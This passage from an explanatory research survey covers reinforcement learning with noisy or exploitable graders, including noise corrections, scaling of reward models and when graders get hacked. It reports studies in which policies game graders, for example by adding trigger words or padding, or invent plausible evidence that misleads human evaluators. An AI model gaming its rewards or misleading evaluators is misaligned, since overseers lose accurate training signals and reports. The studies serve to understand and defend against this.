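Flipping whole groups did the least damage. If the grader inverts every verdict in a group, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. When this happens to a share *f* of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2*f*) times the clean one, so it keeps the right sign as long as *f* is below one half. Flipping individual verdicts also changes the standard deviation that advantages are divided by. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right and each answer earns 1 or 0. With a perfect grader, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 4.1. It averages 3.3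 if 10% of groups are flipped, but about 2.4 if 10% of individual verdicts are. The gap is smaller in the second case because the grader rejects some right answers along with the wrong one, which raises the standard deviation.

Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite. They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping individual answers would only make rewards sparser. The algorithm could explain the difference, since PPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. But most of Plesner and colleagues' comparisons also use just one or two runs.

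A repeat of the whole-group experiment tested more noise levels, with three to six runs each, and averaged each run's last two evaluations instead of choosing its best. Without added noise, the score was 89.0 on a 100-point scale. With 20% of groups flipped, it was 0.6 points lower (95% confidence interval 2.9 lower to 1.8 higher). At 30% it was 2.0 points lower (4.2 lower to 0.2 higher), and at 40% it was 8.4 points lower (13.1 to 3.8 lower). At 50% the average fell to 35.5, and scores varied greatly between runs.

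The current version of the paper claims less than its title does, saying that these intervals allow larger losses and that the results establish no general threshold for safe noise. All the scores come from the same 90 validation problems, and the intervals leave out uncertainty about performance on new problems. A penalty for answers without a code block also stayed accurate throughout, so the policy always had one reliable signal. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to avoid wrong acceptances above all, but the current version explains that its experiment could not have shown this. Its false positive and false negative errors were separate, and each applied to a whole group of answers. If only one occurred, every answer in the group got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from that group, so swapping the two error rates made no difference.

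Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. A policy graded by Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. A policy graded by Qwen3 4B peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. Both graders accepted over 90% of the right results, but the 4B grader's acceptances were less often correct. With one run per grader, the comparison can't isolate what made the difference. Still, the policy with the 4B grader did far worse than policies with 40% of their groups flipped at random, which ended at 0.812. Its reward from the grader kept rising while its true score fell, a sign that its errors were not random. (The theory of *J* does not cover wrong acceptances that a policy learns to trigger.)

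### Why noise can lower the final score

If errors only slow training, then a policy with a noisy grader should eventually catch up. Two ordinary features of training can prevent that.

Developers usually train for a fixed number of steps, so a policy slowed by grading errors is further from the accuracy it would eventually reach when the steps run out. The delay is longest near the end, when few wrong answers remain, so catching up can take much more computation than the early progress suggests.

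The other is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Grading errors weaken the reward's pull but not the penalty's, so the balance point moves back toward the starting model. Suppose a policy starts with 60% wrong answers, and the penalty would stop it at 8.5% if grading were perfect. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' equation, the same penalty stops the policy at about 20% with the earlier grader, whose *J* is 0.5. This is the new endpoint, so more training does not help. But the penalty also protects a policy from a misleading grader, one with a negative *J*, by stopping the policy short of total failure.

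These effects may explain why results vary so much. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) trained with a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, randomly flipping grades lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers had also turned off clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised the score after training on noisy grades by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training set-up.

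### When the answer key is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to contradict all this, but they studied a different kind of error, in which the wrong labels were incorrect answers that the model itself had written. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes through the data. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean training, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points with 100% wrong labels.

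A random flip doesn't depend on what the policy writes, and the next verdict on a similar answer will probably be right. A wrong answer key, however, always rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Suppose that on a mislabelled problem, 20% of the policy's answers are right, 40% match the wrong key, and 40% are wrong in other ways. The grader accepts none of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so *J* on this problem is −0.5. If a tenth of the problems are like this and the rest have correct keys, *J* for the whole dataset is still 0.85, so the grader looks excellent even though it trains the policy in the wrong direction on a tenth of the problems.

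Using the model's own mistakes as wrong labels makes this worse, because the model already tends to write them. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average reward was about two and a half times as high with entirely wrong labels as with correct ones. The model's answers quickly became less varied. Compared with the untrained model, it was slightly more accurate in a single attempt but solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems when given several attempts.

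Lv and colleagues also flipped the grades for all answers to a question together, but this rewarded every wrong answer equally, so the policy had no particular one to converge on. Their training also levelled off within 150 steps of 128 questions, less than one pass through 57,000 problems, so the policy had little chance to learn from the same flipped question twice. Rahman and colleagues, however, used the model's most common mistakes as the wrong labels and still saw Qwen improve with 70% of the labels wrong. This is compatible with Zhu and Kang's result because a model can improve on its starting point and still end up well below what it would have achieved with correct labels.

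### Gains from rewards that carry no information

The claim that training tolerates almost any noise comes largely from Rulin Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a *J* of 0, so they cannot have given the policy any information about which answers were right.

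The same paper reported large gains from labels that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those labels and found that 8 were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the software had missed an equivalent form. They checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 and removed 16.4% of it. On the cleaned set, training with wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its final answer in a box. This undermines the result for wrong labels but doesn't explain the result for random rewards, which never depended on labels.

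One proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. A 20% limit stops a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising above 0.012, but never restricts a token already at 0.9. Training on random rewards can then reinforce whatever the model already does most, and Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a more limited effect, in which training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi also cite an analysis that finds the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal and attributes the gains to the model's strength.

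Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Two other findings in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit this explanation. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark known to be uncontaminated. But this can't be the full explanation if, as the survey also reports, some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

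*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines how the starting model and the prompt affect the results of training. In one experiment, a version of the open model OLMo-2 received strings of random tokens in place of problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In another experiment, two starting models were trained on identical answers and rewards, and one changed much more than the other. The prompt can evidently elicit useful behaviour that a reward given by chance then reinforces.

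The mechanism is unsettled, but random rewards can produce most of a large gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500, so such a gain is weak evidence that the grader was informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend including comparison runs with random rewards and format-only rewards, and testing on problems published after the model was trained. Rad and colleagues included a run with a *J* of 0, which gained only 0.6 points, so their results on code are easier to trust.

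### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, simple algebra can remove the bias from its rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call one version the backward correction. In its standard form, it replaces each reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

For the grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an accepted answer now earns (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as with a perfect grader. But the correction also makes rewards more variable. Accepted and rejected answers are now 2 points apart instead of 1, and with a *J* of 0.1 they would be 10 points apart, so a single wrong verdict would do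 a lot of damage. The correction must also come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise undo it, because the correction only subtracts one constant from all rewards and divides them by another.

A forward correction requires an estimate of only the grader's false negative rate, not of how often it accepts wrong answers. For the same grader, accepted answers can get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, or −*J*, for wrong ones. Training therefore discourages wrong answers whenever *J* is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe how Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections.

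In a test where the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gains with real graders were smaller. Cai and colleagues reported gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues, who estimated the error rates of reward models on a labelled sample, reported gains of up to 6.7 points. The theory would suggest modest gains, because random errors with a positive *J* leave the average direction of training intact, so a correction mostly restores the strength of the signal. Restoring it should matter most when a KL penalty opposes the reward signal.

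Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key. On a mislabelled problem, the grader accepts the favoured wrong answer and rejects the right one. The backward correction in the example would then give the wrong answer 1.4 and the right one −0.6, widening the wrong answer's lead from 1 point to 2. The forward weights would give them 0.2 and −0.8, so the wrong answer would still lead. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates on a dataset with half its labels wrong, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Four other modified algorithms also failed to beat ordinary GRPO consistently, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

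They got the same result with mistakes made by people. Zhu and Kang checked by hand 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Five models with 32B to 685B parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the repaired examples than on the originals. When trained on the originals with the forward correction, they still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than when trained on the repaired examples.

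## What happens when the policy learns to win credit it should not get?

Random errors do limited damage because nothing the policy writes makes them more likely. Other errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as its tone, layout or method. If the feature leads the grader to accept wrong answers and the policy can learn to produce it, the error is **exploitable**. Training then makes the feature more common, so the grader makes more errors even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

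### How a gain turns into a loss

In this version of the earlier selection example, some wrong answers have a feature that makes the grader always accept them. The policy is still right in 40% of its attempts, and the grader still accepts 80% of right answers. Ordinary wrong answers make up 55% of attempts, and the grader accepts 30% of them. Wrong answers with the feature make up the other 5%. Out of 100 attempts, the grader accepts 32 right answers, 16.5 ordinary wrong ones and all 5 with the feature. If the policy trains until its answers have the same mix as those 53.5, it is right 60% of the time. The table shows the results of repeating this step, with *J* recalculated each time from the policy's current answers.

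| Rounds of selection | Right | Ordinary wrong | Always accepted | Share the grader accepts | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 54% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 59.8% | 30.8% | 9.3% | 66% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 13.9% | 14.1% | 76% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 76.0% | 5.5% | 18.5% | 81% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 71.9% | 0.7% | 27.4% | 85% | −0.18 |
| 10 | 46.2% | 0.0% | 53.8% | 91% | −0.20 |

Accuracy rises for three rounds because selection removes ordinary wrong answers, but after that few of them remain. The grader rejects a fifth of the right answers, while some wrong answers are of a kind it always accepts, so their share grows every round. By the twelfth round, accuracy is below the original 40%. The share of answers the grader accepts, which is the reward a developer sees, rises the whole time.

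Suppose the grader can solve 70% of these problems. The policy surpasses the grader in the second round and falls behind it again in the sixth. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have a policy better than its grader, but would lose that advantage if they continued through the sixth.

Rejections of right answers matter more here than they did with random errors alone. If the grader accepted every right answer, the ratio of right answers to the special kind of wrong answer would stay at 8 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 89% instead of falling.

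### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced known kinds of errors into a perfect grader. They trained policies to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task whose answers a program can check exactly. Each policy trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, writing four answers to each problem and never seeing a problem twice. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

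| Error planted in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
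| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Qwen already reached 53.3% with less random sampling, so its plateau at 64.3% is a smaller gain than it looks. OLMo was at 80.0% when training stopped, still far below the result with a perfect grader, so "delay" understates its shortfall.

When the grader accepted approximate answers, the policy learned to get close, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. All four answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, which caused the plateaus. Training with "Certainly" stalled in a similar way. The policy put the word in front of mostly sound working, and the grader stopped distinguishing good working from bad.

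Rewarding the word "python" reinforced not only the word but also a way of answering that was useless for the task. The policy wrote a short program, which it could not run, and then made up a result.

To separate these cases, Egashira and colleagues measured the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage a perfect grader would give to answers that were sampled before training and contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that went with good answers led to plateaus, while those that went with bad answers did harm only if they were common at the start. Two of the runs had almost equal conditional advantages, −0.14 and −0.13, but the phrase appeared in 5.9% of the initial answers in one and 12.8% in the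 other. The first policy ended with 89% of its answers right and the second with 2%.

To exploit a grading error, a policy must also be able to produce its trigger and be rewarded reliably for doing so. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word did not harm it. When the keyword led to acceptance only half the time, the base models no longer exploited it. Most rules that accepted wrong answers of a certain length caused only a delay, apparently because length is hard to control precisely.

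Using the perfect grader on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half of the steps. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why *J* does not predict the outcome

The "python" grader ruined both policies, even though its *J* was close to 1 before training because it accepted every right answer and few wrong ones. The grader that accepted half of wrong answers at random had a *J* of only 0.5 but did little harm.

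A low starting *J* can also be misleading. In one experiment, the grader rejected correct answers written in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at first, so *J* started near 0. Training was delayed but succeeded. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to make the language detector misclassify its answers.

Egashira and colleagues restricted the grader that accepted approximate answers so that it allowed errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. The restricted grader accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so its *J* is higher, but it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors on both sides pulls the policy equally in both directions, while accepting them on only one side teaches it to overestimate or underestimate.

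Recalculating *J* during training would help in the selection example, where accuracy starts to fall just after *J* turns negative. It would not have predicted the "python" collapse. That grader never rejected a right answer, so its *J* could fall to 0 but no lower, and the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts collapse only below 0. With that grader, exact selection would not have reduced accuracy either.

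The missing element is that an update to a neural network never affects one kind of answer alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, include this in a theory with three kinds of answer: right ones (G), wrong ones the grader accepts (H) and wrong ones it rejects (N). They assume that the grader accepts every right answer. If *z* is the logarithm of the ratio of H to G, it changes during training at the rate

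$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here *p* is the share of answers the grader accepts, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Each *s* is the direction to move the weights to make that kind of answer more likely.

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with *q*, so wrong answers do more to determine the next update when they make up more of the accepted answers. This fits the finding that common triggers are the dangerous ones. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more, and negative if they work against them.

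Accuracy can rise even as *q* rises, because accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*) and *p* is rising too. If acceptance (*p*) rises from 80% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers (*q*) rises from 10% to 15%, accuracy rises from 72% to 76.5%. If the wrong share rises to 25% instead, accuracy falls to 67.5%.

### Wrong acceptances that did not spread

Planted errors on arithmetic problems may be unusually easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors made by a real grader. Each MBPP problem comes with about three unit tests, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with these tests and, separately, with about 105 tests per problem, doing five runs of 400 steps for each version. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest loss that would count as harmless.

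Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on 292 new problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. With 95% confidence, the loss from using the original tests was below 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in this share either, though for one of them a four-point rise would probably have gone undetected.

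Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and found that only 48% were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the extra tests.

The wrong programs that passed the tests did not spread. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have let them persist without teaching them. They earn the same credit as correct programs, so selection does not favour them. The gaps in the tests also differ from problem to problem, so a program that exploits a gap on one problem is useless on the next, whereas the word "python" earned credit everywhere. This last explanation is an inference from the two experiments, neither of which tested it directly.

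Graders that are themselves language models tend to have weaknesses that apply to many problems at once. They often give credit for form, such as signs of careful reasoning where no reasoning follows. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained on a process reward model's scores lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were merely reworded. In another, five of ten runs against a yes-or-no model judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into answers with no content. The other five did not collapse, so the same weakness need not ruin every policy.

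Zhang's result therefore shows only that gaps in unit tests did little harm to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a few hundred steps. A larger policy or a longer run might find a trick that works across many problems.

### The older evidence from reward models

Researchers had measured this pattern before reasoning models existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They called it the gold model, and it is a reference judge in the terms used here. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

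The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far training has moved it. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later damage. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of β times that distance.

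With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and falls back to zero when *d* is 7.4. Larger graders had a smaller β, while α hardly depended on their size. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to *d* = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. A better grader in this experiment therefore let training go further before it began to lower the score, but did not prevent the decline. The same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

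Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't exploit a given grader faster than a smaller one, contrary to what they had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between the grader's score and the gold score was almost the same. But they tried only two sizes of policy, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable ones. By contrast, NVIDIA later reported that its more capable policies increasingly exploited the reward model.

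The gold model was also a reward model with the same architecture as the models trained to imitate it, so the curves would not show any mistakes they all shared.

### People as the weak grader

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens to human graders with limited time. In one task, a 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a 7B model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

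Training used automated rewards rather than the evaluators' judgments. For the passages, the reward came from two models of human judgment, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgments of this task. For the programs, it came from the two easiest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
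|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. After the models were trained on task judgments, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong answers were.

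Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained. Carelessness does not explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

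The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators had played no part in the training, so the policy had learned something that worked on human judgment generally. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or better tools might not have been fooled.

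### Why error rates measured before training mislead

A grader's error rate depends on which answers it is averaged over. Before training, those answers come from the untrained policy, and they may include very few of the wrong answers that the grader always accepts. Suppose this kind makes up 0.1% of attempts at the start of the selection example, instead of 5%. The grader's *J* is then 0.499, indistinguishable in practice from the 0.5 it would have without the weakness. A developer who checked 1,000 answers by hand would have a 37% chance of finding none of this kind. If the policy keeps writing such answers, they still overtake the right ones after 27 rounds.

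Researchers have measured this drift during training in a few settings. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false positive rate rose from low to nearly 1. Gupta and Joshi cite a run graded by the policy's own majority vote, in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a cheap model graded by rubric, reward kept climbing long after a stronger panel's scores had levelled off. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

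Testing a grader before training can be more informative if the test includes answers the policy does not write yet. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4B models to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can list exactly which facts mattered. One of their imperfect graders checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. They first tested it on constructed explanations, some padded with irrelevant facts, and it ranked the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time. It also tended to score explanations too high.

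As these signs suggested, the policy learned to cite about eight facts where three would do. The grader's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A policy trained on the exact score reached 0.87. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure from such tests plus a short trial run, but the amount of damage did not replicate across their set-ups. The method also requires someone to think of the padding beforehand.

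A developer also cannot discover the problem by studying the training record more closely. Moya and colleagues prove that if the record contains only the answers, the grader's verdicts and quantities derived from them, it would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so any alarm based on it would go off equally often in both cases. In their experiments, correctness labels for some of the accepted answers were enough to reduce wrong acceptances and raise accuracy, but those labels had to come from a source other than the grader.

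## How much does the grader's size matter compared with the policy's?

When a policy learns to exploit its grader, an obvious remedy is a larger grader, which NVIDIA chose. Earlier experiments also favored larger graders. Gao and colleagues could train for longer against larger reward models before quality fell, and Plesner and colleagues got a much better policy from a 30B grader than from a 4B one. But a large grader could help either because it is good at grading or because it is more capable than the policy. In the first case, a developer can keep a good grader as policies improve, but in the second, the grader has to grow with the policy.

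### Larger graders in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the grader and the policy in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their policies wrote short stories, a task no program can check. To make a reference judge, the researchers fine-tuned a 32B Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the judge's labels on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories to train graders with 0.6B to 14B parameters.

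Graders of each size came in two kinds. Answer-only graders name the better story immediately and were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the reference judge's verdicts. Reasoning graders write out their thinking first and were trained with GRPO, rewarded for matching the reference judge's verdict.

The policies had 0.6B to 8B parameters. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the grader compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise, they trained the policy on it with online direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other one. Runs lasted about 460 steps. The reference judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

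A 4B policy reached a peak rating of 1488 when trained with a 4B answer-only grader, 1549 with an 8B one and 1719 with a 14B one. The policy trained with the 14B grader would therefore beat the one trained with the 4B grader about 79% of the time, so a larger grader kept helping well beyond the policy's own size. Larger reasoning graders also helped more, but less consistently, as the peak was 1507 with the 8B one and 1451 with the 14B one.

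Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy, grader size and grader type. For answer-only graders, each doubling of the policy's size was associated with 176 more rating points, and each doubling of the grader's with 136. For reasoning graders, the figures were 119 and 116. The grader's size therefore mattered nearly as much as the policy's in this experiment. Its relative importance may be even greater, since a larger policy presumably writes better stories before any training. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it may not predict other runs, because it has six coefficients for 16 data points and each point comes from a single run.

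### More accurate graders, worse policies

At every size, reasoning graders agreed with the reference judge on held-out pairs of human-written stories more often than answer-only graders did. But policies trained with answer-only graders usually did better than those trained with reasoning graders. The table shows the size of that lead when each policy was at its peak.

| Policy | Grader | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
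|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only graders did better in seven of the eight settings, by a clear margin in five. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons between stories, not how much results might vary if the training were repeated.

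The two kinds of grader differ in format and training method, so the table can't show that reasoning itself did the harm. Raychev and colleagues kept both the same in a second test, where they saved a 4B reasoning grader at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The grader agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

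These results depend heavily on the reference judge, which is an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share biases with the answer-only graders. To check this, the researchers had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from policies trained with each kind of grader. It picked the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The count was 17 of 40 (42.5%) with 4B graders and 25 of 40 (62.5%) with 14B graders, well below the win rates of roughly 68% and 82% implied by the Elo leads in the table. So even if the advantage is real, its measured size probably reflects the reference judge's biases.

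A policy could also get a high rating without writing varied stories. When the policy and grader both had 4B parameters, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

### When only the policy grows

With a fixed 4B reasoning grader, larger policies reached their best sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their peak when training ended, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy had the highest peak of the four, then lost ground while the smaller ones were still improving. After the 4B policy's peak, its rating by the reference judge fell from 803 to 501, while its rating by its own grader rose from 1808 to 1972. (The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable. The first pair also comes from a different set of comparisons from the ratings above.)

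The larger policy seems to have found the grader's weaknesses faster here, but this didn't happen with the 4B answer-only grader. The 8B policy trained on that grader's verdicts peaked at step 450, with the highest rating of any combination. A policy twice the size of its grader can evidently keep improving for hundreds of steps, though how long depends on the grader.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* varied only the policy. Policies with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded them by rubric. It gave all three similar rewards by the end of training, but a panel of stronger models scored the larger policies higher. During training, GPT-4o-mini credited the policies with meeting more criteria. The panel rejected a growing share of these new credits, and that share rose at a comparable rate for all three policies. Gao and colleagues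 had also found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model faster. Neither experiment supports the idea that exploitation worsens steadily with policy size, although both used policies far less capable than those in NVIDIA's report.

### The grader's ability or the gap

Separating the two explanations requires comparing a good grader that has a small lead over its policy with a worse grader that has a larger lead. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, built such pairs. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K school mathematics. The graders, which had 0.6B to 8B parameters, saw no reference answer and gave a verdict without reasoning first.

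Wang measured how much of its initial resistance to wrong answers each grader lost. A grader that accepts 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later has lost 31 of a possible 84 points, or 37%. The 3B grader lost 82% of its resistance when grading a 0.5B policy, while the 7B grader lost 41% when grading a 1.5B policy. Half of the 3B grader's loss occurred within about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B grader. The 3B grader lost more even though it had 6.3 times its policy's parameters and the 7B grader had 4.9 times, so the size gap did not determine the result. A second pair chosen in advance gave the same result.

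Within each model family, the larger grader also lost less of its resistance, but graders of similar size from different families lost very different amounts. With the 0.5B policy, a 7B Qwen grader lost 37%, an 8B Llama grader 67% and a 7B OLMo grader 85%.

The evidence that the gap doesn't matter is limited. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the grader's ability. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the experiment barely tests the case where the policy is clearly stronger. For that case, Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues, who found that making the grader even weaker sped up the exploitation.

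The experiment also shows that a grader larger than the policy doesn't guarantee improvement. None of the graders produced a detectable gain on new problems, measured by the policy's most likely answer. The 0.5B policy stayed at 33% with the 7B Qwen grader, which had about 15 times as many parameters, and fell to 9% with the 1.5B one. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the 0.5B policy still had no detectable gain, but the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the graders were the reason that at least the larger policy had failed to improve.

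### Larger graders that only delay the decline

Liu and colleagues examined grader size in ordinary assistant tasks, with longer training. Their reference judge, a large reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers, and they trained Qwen3 graders with 1.7B to 14B parameters to reproduce the scores. They then used these graders to train three policies of 4B to 8B parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 new requests.

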